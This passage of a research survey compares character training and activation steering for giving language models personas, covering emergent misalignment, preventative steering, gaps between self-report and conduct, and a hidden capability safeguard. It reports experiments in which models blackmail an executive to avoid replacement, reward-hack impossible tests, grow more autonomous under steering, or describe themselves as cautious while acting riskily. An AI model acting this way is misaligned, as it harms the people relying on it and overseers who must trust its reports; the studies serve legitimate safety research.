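$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the larger model's answer and $y^-$ is the small model's own. The probabilities $\pi$ come from the model in training, and $\pi_0$ from the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and Maiya and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start both logarithms are 0, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the in-character answer $y^+$ by 5 and lowers that of the plain answer $y^-$ by 5, the bracket equals 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. The researchers also added a penalty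 for moving too far from the original model.

They didn't rewrite the original weights directly. They used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adds to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{128}{64}BA$$

The 64 is the rank, the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its $A$ and $B$ together have about 0.5 million. The developer can therefore store the character in a file separate from the model.

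Introspection seems to add details that are not in the constitution. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote in its own biography that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". When asked for a haiku, the original Llama and the humorous version trained only with distillation both wrote about snow. After introspection, the humorous version compared its thoughts to popcorn. These examples are hand-picked, but the researchers also measured the change in character more systematically.

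Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which, and a judge guessed the choice from the answer. They repeated this with many pairs drawn from about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. The rankings of the three original models had an average correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after all three received the loving persona. This is good evidence that the method is reproducible, because it produced similar characters in models from three companies. Maiya and colleagues didn't run the same test on steered models.

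### When users try to break the character

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each method held a character by adding an instruction to each of 500 ordinary prompts. They used eight instructions, some to stop role-playing and others to write in a neutral style. They then used a separate classifier, trained to recognise the 11 personas, to predict the persona from each answer.

Models with only a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. With steering, Llama and Gemma resisted the instructions much better, but Qwen did poorly. Character training had the best average across the models, and the full training process did better than distillation alone.

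The comparison used a fairly weak steering method. The researchers took the main direction of variation between in-character and ordinary answers, added it at about three-quarters of the layers, and tuned the strength by hand to 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. One published answer from the steered sarcastic Llama collapses into capital letters and a long chain of hyphenated words. Calibration with a coherence floor would probably have ruled out that setting, so the result is better evidence against hand-tuned steering than against steering in general. Lambert's statement that fine-tuning is more robust than prompting rests on the same paper, so it isn't independent support.

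The test also counts all resistance as good, even though one of the eight instructions is a polite request for a neutral, natural tone. If an upset pupil asked the homework assistant to stop joking, a model that scored well might keep going. A developer would want the character to survive attempts to remove it but yield to a reasonable request, and a single score can't show whether a model does both.

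A second test is closer to persona drift. The original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". With introspection, the classifier's scores were 0.95 on Llama, 0.86 on Qwen and 0.95 on Gemma, where 1 is perfect. With distillation alone, they were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. The trained model thus returned to its character after an out-of-character answer. But the test covers only one further turn, and nobody has run the 28-turn student conversations from the previous section on a model trained for its role.

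The researchers also had a judge choose the more coherent of two answers. These are the shares of comparisons that character training won:

| Opponent | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the answers that the trained models learned to imitate, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for human raters and other judges.

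They conclude that character training has little or no effect on general ability, except for the malicious persona, but their figures are more mixed. Training Qwen on the loving persona lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.4%, and raised its accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test from 59.5% to 70.0%. Both changes are far larger than the standard errors, which are just over one point. Developers who train a loving persona should check whether the model has also become less truthful.

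### Adding and subtracting traits

The strongest case for steering comes from *PERSONA*, which builds a character as a weighted sum of trait vectors:

$$v_{\text{character}} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

A developer can also subtract a vector to suppress its trait. In the paper's tests, subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one produced a model that was still extraverted but less agreeable. Steering requires no training, so a developer can try another combination just by changing the weight on each vector.

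One experiment checks whether the side effects add up as well. It steers towards inventiveness and nervousness and also measures carelessness, which nobody asked for:

| Vector added at strength 1 | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both increases to the starting score of 2.8 gives a predicted score of 11.2, which is exactly the measured score. The exact match is partly luck, since scores elsewhere in the paper have margins of error of about a point, but the traits clearly combined well.

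Other pairs may not, as Zeng and colleagues' tests of trait pairs and Hewitt's trained vectors showed. The paper describes its own vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly perpendicular), but the calm and dependable vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees, and the outgoing and careless vectors have a similarity of 0.64. A developer who wants an outgoing tutor should therefore check whether it has started skipping steps.

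The headline comparison uses PersonalityBench, a test with about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. A judge scores each end of a trait from 1 to 5, and the two scores add up to a maximum of 10. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Average | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.86 | 9.42 | 9.66 |
| Persona vectors | 9.60 | 9.45 | 9.79 | 9.81 |
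| Prompt with a detailed trait description | 9.43 | 9.46 | 9.54 | 9.21 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 | 9.50 | 7.18 | 6.31 |

The paper calls fine-tuning the upper bound, but the vectors scored higher on three of the five traits. The top three averages are within 0.2 points of one another and close to the maximum, so the benchmark can barely show which method is best. If these scores show that steering matches fine-tuning, they also show that a good prompt comes close. The fine-tuned model used an ordinary small LoRA, without the constitution or introspection that Maiya and colleagues used.

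PersonalityBench doesn't test most of what makes a character lasting. The questions are separate, the answers stop at 512 tokens, and no user tries to change the persona. The paper's own multi-turn benchmark has 100 dialogues with eight scenarios each. Before every answer, the model picks a strength from −2 to 2 for each trait based on the situation. In one scenario, a food-truck owner with a growing queue is invited to join a trade association. The unsteered model replies politely and calmly, while the steered one sounds overwhelmed, as the scenario requires.

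Judges preferred the adaptive steering in 73% to 91% of comparisons across six models, but every comparison was with the unsteered model. None was with a character-trained model or a model prompted to work out the right mood before answering. The result therefore supports adjusting a character to the situation but doesn't show that vectors are the best way to do it.

### How far a trained character spreads

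Fine-tuning can also be unreliable, because a model may learn more than the developer intended. In a well-known example, training on insecure code made models praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A milder version could affect ordinary personas. For instance, a tutor trained to be encouraging about essays might also encourage dangerous ideas.

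This spread turns out to be partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. For each pair of subjects, the rates roughly followed a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

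Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour in the training subject, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share in another subject. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Lowering the slope $b$ reduces unsafe answers in another subject only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Suppose $a$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time has a position of 1 in medicine and 0.1 in the other subject, where it gives unsafe answers 54% of the time. Lowering $b$ to 0.3 would reduce this to 42%. But if the model gave unsafe medical advice only 16% of the time, the same change would raise the rate in the other subject from 14% to 21%.

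The same line fitted models from different families, so it could help a developer who has already measured a few models predict results for another. For a model left out of the fit, predictions typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice. OLMo-3 7B was one exception when the researchers trained on advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine. Its slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

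The usual ways of making training gentler did little to contain the spread. When researchers changed the LoRA rank or the penalty on large weights, less spread mostly came with less of the intended behaviour. Training only the last three layers did reduce the spread of unsafe advice relative to the intended behaviour. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 for those layers, compared with 0.63 for the first three. But sycophancy appeared about as often in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained, so a developer can't count on confining it to one topic.

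Mukherjee and colleagues then steered Qwen2.5-14B with vectors taken from a model they had trained to give unsafe advice. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and its slope showed no consistent trend with depth. So knowing the best layer for adding a trait with a vector doesn't help a developer much in choosing which layers to train. The steering slopes were noisy and came from one model and one persona, so the experiment doesn't establish which method spreads a trait less.

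The training method can also affect how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when they trained a small LoRA, which takes less compute, but only 0.3% of the time when they trained all the weights on the same data.

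### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

Steering can also limit what a model learns from fine-tuning. In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains this as supplying a constant "dose" of the trait, so that the weights need to change less to produce it during training.

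Suppose a model's activations sit at 1 along the sycophancy direction, and the model would fit its training answers best at 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activations reach 5, and they stay there. If the developer adds a steering vector that raises the activations by 4 during training, they are already at 5, so the weights don't need to change in that direction. When the developer removes the vector, the activations return to 1.

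| Vector during training | Change the weights learn | Position after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 5 |
| +4 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | +8 | 9 |

The last row shows why pushing away from the trait can backfire. Training adjusts the weights to overcome the push, and nothing opposes that adjustment once the push is removed. Drake and Eberstadt observed something like this in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. However, they ran each condition only once.

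Real training examples need different amounts of steering, so a constant vector will be too strong for some and too weak for others. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) notes that effective vectors usually bring out the unwanted trait in ordinary steering, so developers can at least test a vector before training with it. The method may have other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that earlier work favoured the method because it preserved general ability, but didn't check whether the model still refused harmful requests.

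A more drastic option is to delete the relevant directions throughout training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for them in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through the model after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences in four unrelated subject areas shared a small set of directions, called a subspace.

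During fine-tuning on bad advice, he removed this subspace from the activations:

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. If they were the first two axes of a three-number activation, (2, 3, 5) would become (0, 0, 5).

| Subspace removed during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Random, with the same number of dimensions | 27.5% |
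| Persona | 0.0% |

The random control makes this strong evidence that the persona subspace mattered, at least in this model. Adding the subspace to the original model also produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The timing of the removal made a large difference. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment.

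However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf had set out to keep the score within 5 percentage points of its starting value, so by his own standard the intervention failed to separate the narrow behaviour from the broader misalignment. The two results aren't fully independent, because both use the same judge's alignment score, and a model whose answers all score as well aligned can't also count as a bad adviser.

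A real developer wouldn't mind if a model stopped giving bad advice, but the experiment can't show whether the model lost a harmful disposition or the ability to play a flawed character at all. The distinction is crucial to a developer building a sarcastic tutor, who needs the model to keep that ability. Training only the later layers comes closer to what such a developer needs, since it kept the trained behaviour and reduced its spread, though only for unsafe advice.

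### Costs, changes and individual settings

For a developer choosing how to give an assistant its character, the practical differences are:

| | Activation steering | Character training |
|---|---|---|
| **Setup** | A few hundred answers per trait, plus calibration | Thousands of answers and conversations per character, plus training |
| **Changing the character** | Between requests | New data and another training run |
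| **Undoing it** | Set the strength to zero | Remove the add-on or restore the old weights |
| **Settings for each user** | One strength per trait | Usually one add-on per character |
| **Resisting users** | Varies by model | Best average in the break-character test |

**Setup** takes less work with steering, but the difference is smaller than you would expect from the number of answers each method needs. With steering, the developer has to find the best layer and strength for each trait, then test the combination. Character training handles all the traits together. *Open Character Training* used an average of about 14 million tokens of data per character and model, and the same procedure worked on all three models without separate tuning. The trained model also runs on ordinary software, since there is no vector to add at each token.

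A character is clearly **faster to change** with steering than with character training. If parents complain that the homework assistant jokes too much, the developer can lower one steering strength the same afternoon. With character training, someone has to revise the constitution, generate new answers and train again, and the new version may also differ in other ways.

**Reversibility** depends on how the developer stored the training. A LoRA file is almost as easy to remove as a vector, unless someone has merged it into the weights or trained the model further on top of it. Removing one unwanted trait from a finished model is much harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a harmful disposition out of trained weights, and none worked. In one, about 97% of the directions he found in the edited model lay inside the subspace he had tried to clear.

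Steering needs much less storage than fine-tuning when each user has individual settings. One vector for Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 8 kilobytes, while a rank-64 LoRA covering all the matrices in the model's layers would have about 168 million numbers and take up about 336 megabytes. If users share ten vectors, each user's whole personality profile is just ten strengths. This suits products in which people adjust their own assistant, but each new combination of strengths is also a character that nobody may have tested.

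Character training appears to give better **resistance to users** than steering does, but the only evidence so far is one study of small models. Text in the prompt can also override steering, as when a character description cancelled the effect of Frising and Balcells' vector.

A developer could combine fine-tuning and steering by training the main character into the weights and controlling one or two harmless traits, such as humour, with a vector. They would need to build and calibrate the vector on the trained model, because fine-tuning can change how strongly an old vector works. They would also need to repeat the break-character test at the highest and lowest settings users can choose.

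## Whether steered models act as they speak

A homework assistant mostly produces text, so a cautious tone may be all its developer needs. But if an agent that runs commands or spends money sounds cautious but doesn't act cautiously, its supervisors may give it more freedom than its actions justify.

Steering a model toward boldness can change how it talks without changing how it acts. A boldness vector raises the probability of words that bold characters use. But a sensible bet depends on the odds and the stakes, and the layers that compute it may not use the boldness direction.

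### Questionnaire answers as a guide to conduct

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 assistant models with personality questionnaires and with tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

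Persona prompts didn't close the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. The researchers told models to be agreeable, then tested how well each measure predicted whether a model had received the prompt. A one-standard-deviation rise in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by roughly 40 to 80, depending on the prompt's wording. The same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.4.

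One objection is that broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models what they intended to do in specific tasks. When the models did the tasks in the same conversation, their intentions and related attitudes predicted their behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 across three tasks. When the models did the tasks in separate conversations, only two of the 11 kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to about zero, probably because the models' earlier answers, which had been acting as an instruction, were no longer in the conversation.

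Another objection is that questionnaires written for people don't suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new questions about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests. Self-reported boldness still correlated at only 0.10 with human ratings of the models' answers. With 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is imprecise, but the average correlation across five traits was also low, at 0.09.

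In all these studies, the questionnaire and the task put the model in different situations, so differences between the prompts might explain the gap. Steering is a better test because a researcher can make the same change to the activations in both.

### The same vector in questionnaires and gambling tasks

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured conduct with two tasks from psychology:

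- **Cards.** The model learns how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards, what a gain card pays and what a loss card costs. It then states how many cards it would turn over.
- **Balloons.** Each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and wipes out its earnings. The model states how many times it would pump.

Two questionnaires measured self-reported risk-taking. One was a Big Five personality questionnaire, whose scores were combined into a risk-taking profile. The other was DOSPERT, in which respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things.

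The researchers steered each model towards risk and then away from it, and called the difference in log-odds between the two results the swing. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of turning over more than half the cards when steered towards risk and a 20% chance when steered away. The log-odds are 0.41 and −1.39, so the swing is 1.79. The researchers compared each swing with those from random vectors. If the random swings average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, a swing of 1.79 is about 9 standard deviations above average. They counted an effect as real only above 3.5 standard deviations.

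The nine ways of building a vector fall into four families. These are the median scores:

| Source of the vector | Example | Conduct | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices (2) | Card games where it chose many cards, minus games where it chose few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers (3) | Someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
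| Big Five profiles (2) | Someone curious, outgoing and careless | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors made from descriptions of a person changed what the models said about themselves but not what they chose. They passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 behavior tests. The methods that failed included the standard persona-vector recipe, applied to a "risk-seeking and bold" character. Steering at eight times the usual strength didn't help. The methods ranked similarly when the same texts were in the prompt instead, so switching to a prompt probably wouldn't solve the problem.

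Vectors built from the model's own choices had the opposite effect, but they may not represent boldness. The games in which a model chose many cards probably had better odds, so the vectors could be making every game look favourable. A vector built from one task also kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other.

The scores measure how clearly an effect stands out from random steering, not how many more cards a model would turn over. The tasks are also a limited test of conduct, because the model only states a number, without reasoning first, and faces no consequences for a bad choice. Self-report and conduct still differed, which is striking because both were short written answers.

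### Separate directions for words and choices

Task instructions seemed to affect both outputs, but much of their effect on conduct came from a shortcut. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible, for example, also favours large numbers in general. Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 vectors for shortcuts such as large quantities and answer formats, and removed those directions from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on conduct, too little to pass the threshold at any strength, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

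The directions that changed conduct were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report. Removing all the self-report families' directions from the conduct vectors left 92% to 97% of their effect. This makes it possible to combine a conduct vector $B$ with a self-report vector $S$, both of length 1:

$$v = \text{normalize}\left[(1-\beta)B + s\beta S\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on self-report, and $s$ is 1 or −1. If $B$ = (1, 0), $S$ = (0, 1) and $\beta$ = 0.4, the combined vector is (0.83, 0.55) when $s$ is 1 and (0.83, −0.55) when $s$ is −1. Both vectors steer conduct by the same amount in the same direction, but they steer self-report in opposite directions.

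With $s$ = 1, conduct and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With $s$ = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. Combining vectors therefore restored agreement, but the test counted only whether the directions matched, so a small shift in conduct counted as much as a large one. The agreement also depended on the sign the researchers chose. Someone with access to a model's activations could instead make it describe itself as cautious while it took more risks.

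### Emotion vectors and blackmail

In other experiments, steering has changed models' behavior a great deal. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions. To make the vectors, they had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them. They stress that the vectors don't show that the model feels anything.

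In one test, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers added or subtracted vectors 5% as long as the average activation:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperation | 72% |
| Away from desperation | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% |

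The experiment used an early version of the model because the released one recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. The figures therefore show what steering can do but don't measure how dangerous the released model is.

The team also tried seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. A model can still pass by reward hacking, or satisfying the tests in a way that defeats their purpose, such as by writing the expected answers into the code. As the team raised the strength of the desperation vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70%. Raising the calm vector over the same range reduced the rate from about 65% to 10%.

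The text didn't always reveal the change in behaviour. Steering away from calm produced outbursts in capital letters, but a model steered towards desperation could cheat while its reasoning showed no sign of emotion. A judge that scored only tone would have missed the cheating. The reverse happened with descriptions of risk-takers, which changed style but not behaviour.

Counting only one kind of bad action can also make worse behavior look like an improvement. As the strength of the anger vector increased, blackmail peaked at 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model was exposing the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to use as blackmail.

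Reducing nervousness made the model sound confident but also increased blackmail, and adding calm increased sycophancy. A developer who wants an ordinary persona, such as a calm, confident assistant, would need to check for both blackmail and sycophancy.

It isn't clear why these vectors changed behavior when descriptions of risk-takers did not. One possible reason is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length before acting, so the vector could influence every step, while the gambling tasks required a number immediately. Repeating the card task with reasoning would test this. Another is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than the four small models.

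Trait vectors can also change an agent's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that each of five trait vectors mainly made an agent more autonomous and less deferential. The risk-calibration vector changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but risk calibration by only 0.40. The autonomy vector raised the share of the agent's tool calls that executed code from 0% to 48%.

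### Steering against reward hacking

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce cheating in Qwen3.5-27B, which worked as a coding agent for up to 120 turns per task. They built one vector from the difference between passages where the model decided to cheat and passages where it declined. They trained a second vector to make honest statements more likely at the points where the model had cheated.

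They then ran 30 programming tasks twice each, with impossible tests to measure cheating and with the original tests to measure ordinary performance:

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Prompt with rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference of means, constant strength of 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference of means, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
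| Trained vector, constant strength of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Trained vector, capped at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |

The fall in cheating was large and appeared with almost every method, but the effect on ordinary performance is less certain. With 60 runs, the 90% confidence interval around the unsteered model's 75% is 65% to 83%. The 82% in the table therefore isn't good evidence of an improvement, especially since it is the best result from 20 steering settings. With so few runs, a loss of several points could also go unnoticed.

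The drop in cheating may not come entirely from greater honesty. The difference-of-means vector partly overlapped with a direction for ending a stretch of reasoning, so steering against cheating also pushed the model to finish and submit its work.

A prompt did about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that steering is more robust, because most of the prompt's benefit disappeared when they added an instruction from the "task owner" to ignore any rule that prevented the tests from passing. But they didn't give the steered model the same instruction, which might have overridden the vector too.

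The vectors reduced cheating outside programming but did not eliminate it. On a set of written tasks, the model cheated 42% of the time without steering and 23% with the trained vector at a strength of 20. Unusable answers rose from 4% to 11%. A version of the vector trained on sentences better suited to these tasks reduced cheating to 12%, with 6% of answers unusable.

### Testing a steered agent

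*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores style and conduct separately. Besides the usual judge's rating of the trait, the researchers record the decision itself, such as how many dollars the model shares with another player. An agent with access to tools needs a wider test. Suppose a company steers a purchasing agent towards caution:

| What to measure | Example |
|---|---|
| The intended change | How often it places a doubtful order without asking |
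| Other ways to cause the same harm | How often it splits a large order to avoid needing approval |
| Conduct in a different task | How often it deletes records without a backup |
| Ordinary work | How many routine orders it completes correctly |
| Self-description | Whether its account of its caution, given in a separate conversation, matches its record |

The company should repeat these measurements with no steering, with a random vector of the same length, and with a prompt instructing the agent to be cautious. It should also let the agent work through whole tasks, since a single answer can't show what the agent does after a setback.

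Detecting rare actions requires many runs. When Meek and colleagues saw no cheating in 60 runs, the confidence interval for the cheating rate still extended to 4%. At that rate, an agent would cheat on about 400 of 10,000 similar tasks.

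## Steering in products, from Golden Gate Claude to Claude Fable 5

Researchers usually test steered models on their own machines, where nobody else depends on the answers. A product serves many people at once, and they may reasonably want to know what the company has changed. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet on its website for 24 hours.

### Golden Gate Claude

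Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One became active whenever the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. The researchers turned this feature up by adding a fixed amount of its direction in activation space to the residual stream, without telling the model to play a part.

The resulting model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers. If a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to say the bridge, so the steering had affected how it described itself as well as which topics it brought up.

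Anthropic called this a precise, surgical change to the model's activations. The effect on behaviour was much less precise, because the model brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant. This was good evidence that the feature affected what the model wrote, but it also made the model unsuitable for everyday use. Anthropic presented the model only as a research demonstration and warned that it might behave in jarring ways.

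### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a more careful test of the same model, covering 29 features related to social bias and political views at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy in two tests of knowledge, MMLU and PubMedQA. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The same range worked for all 29 features, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one safe limit for many settings.

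The range may be narrower for long answers. Izawa and colleagues later found that a small Qwen model's MMLU scores hardly changed while its written answers deteriorated badly. Anthropic's researchers read some steered answers and saw a pattern similar to that in the test scores, but they didn't score the answers systematically.

Even inside the usable range, features often affected more than their labels suggested. These are the changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

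| Feature | Expected effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

A feature specifically about immigration changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the bias score, although someone might expect it to make the model less biased.

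The problem arises because researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them, which shows what a feature detects but not how steering with it changes the model's answers. A feature labelled "patience" might become active in any text about patience, including complaints about people who lack it. Persona vectors avoid part of this problem because researchers build them from answers that show the trait, but the vectors still need testing for side effects.

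Turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. But in a small comparison on abortion and immigration, prompts were about as precise as features. The researchers also steered both the user's question and the answer, and they estimated each result from ten samples per question, which added noise. They concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

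### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Steering vectors next drew wide attention for a different purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. The card disclosed a safeguard that would make the model less helpful with certain requests without telling the user.

Anthropic soon replaced that passage, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the original. The original lists example methods for limiting the model, including modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (such as LoRA). Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

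News reports disagreed about which requests the limit covered. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, opens by describing a limit on using the model for AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the original card has a narrower target. The card names requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised AI chips.

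The card gives these only as examples, so the exact boundary is unclear. A university group training a small model on several machines also needs distributed training software, and it couldn't have known whether its questions would count.

Reports also differed about what happened to flagged requests. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as quietly sending them to a weaker model. According to the original card, however, Fable 5 itself would still answer under the hidden safeguard, but less effectively. The safeguard that replaced it introduced switching to another model, and users can see when this happens.

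It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic ever used steering vectors for this. The original wording of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists them among possible methods but doesn't say which one the released model used. The revised version says only that the first safeguard modified Claude's capabilities at runtime, which could mean steering or another method. It adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which can result from excessive steering but also from a badly chosen prompt or fine-tune.

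Whichever method was used, the safeguard limited Claude's help with a narrow set of tasks and did not give it a persona. It is relevant to persona control because a leading company considered steering vectors usable in a flagship product, applied only to selected requests. The same technique could make an answer warmer or more cautious, and the user would be just as unlikely to notice.

The system card is clearer about how Anthropic uses steering internally. In one example, an interpretability researcher asked Claude to help test a new steering direction, and Claude wrote the tools to build the vectors, ran the experiment and reported the results. Anthropic's safety tests also include steering to reduce the model's awareness that its work is being graded.

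### Why the secrecy mattered

Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the restriction. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports worries that researchers could no longer benchmark the model properly and that users could no longer trust it. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on model training, objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him.

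In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explains that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, and making it robust enough to withstand that takes time. A user who sees a refusal can reword the request until the model stops refusing. Users get no such signal from a hidden safeguard, so the company could target it more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

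A hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one, which weakens this argument. Suppose the safeguard wrongly flags a student's question about training a small model. If the safeguard is visible, the student knows to try another tool, but if it is hidden, the student may spend a week building on a deliberately poor answer. Students also can't report an error they don't notice, which makes it harder for the company to learn how often errors occur.

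Anthropic apologised and announced the change the day after the release. Flagged requests in its apps now go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the API, which lets their software send requests to the model, get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to switch models automatically. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the system.

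Visible switching also lets testers interpret benchmark results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Anthropic reports that safety refusals moved 20.9% of Fable 5's runs to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the same model without those safeguards. Outside testers can count the switches too, whereas if the model had silently weakened some answers, they would have seen only a lower score.

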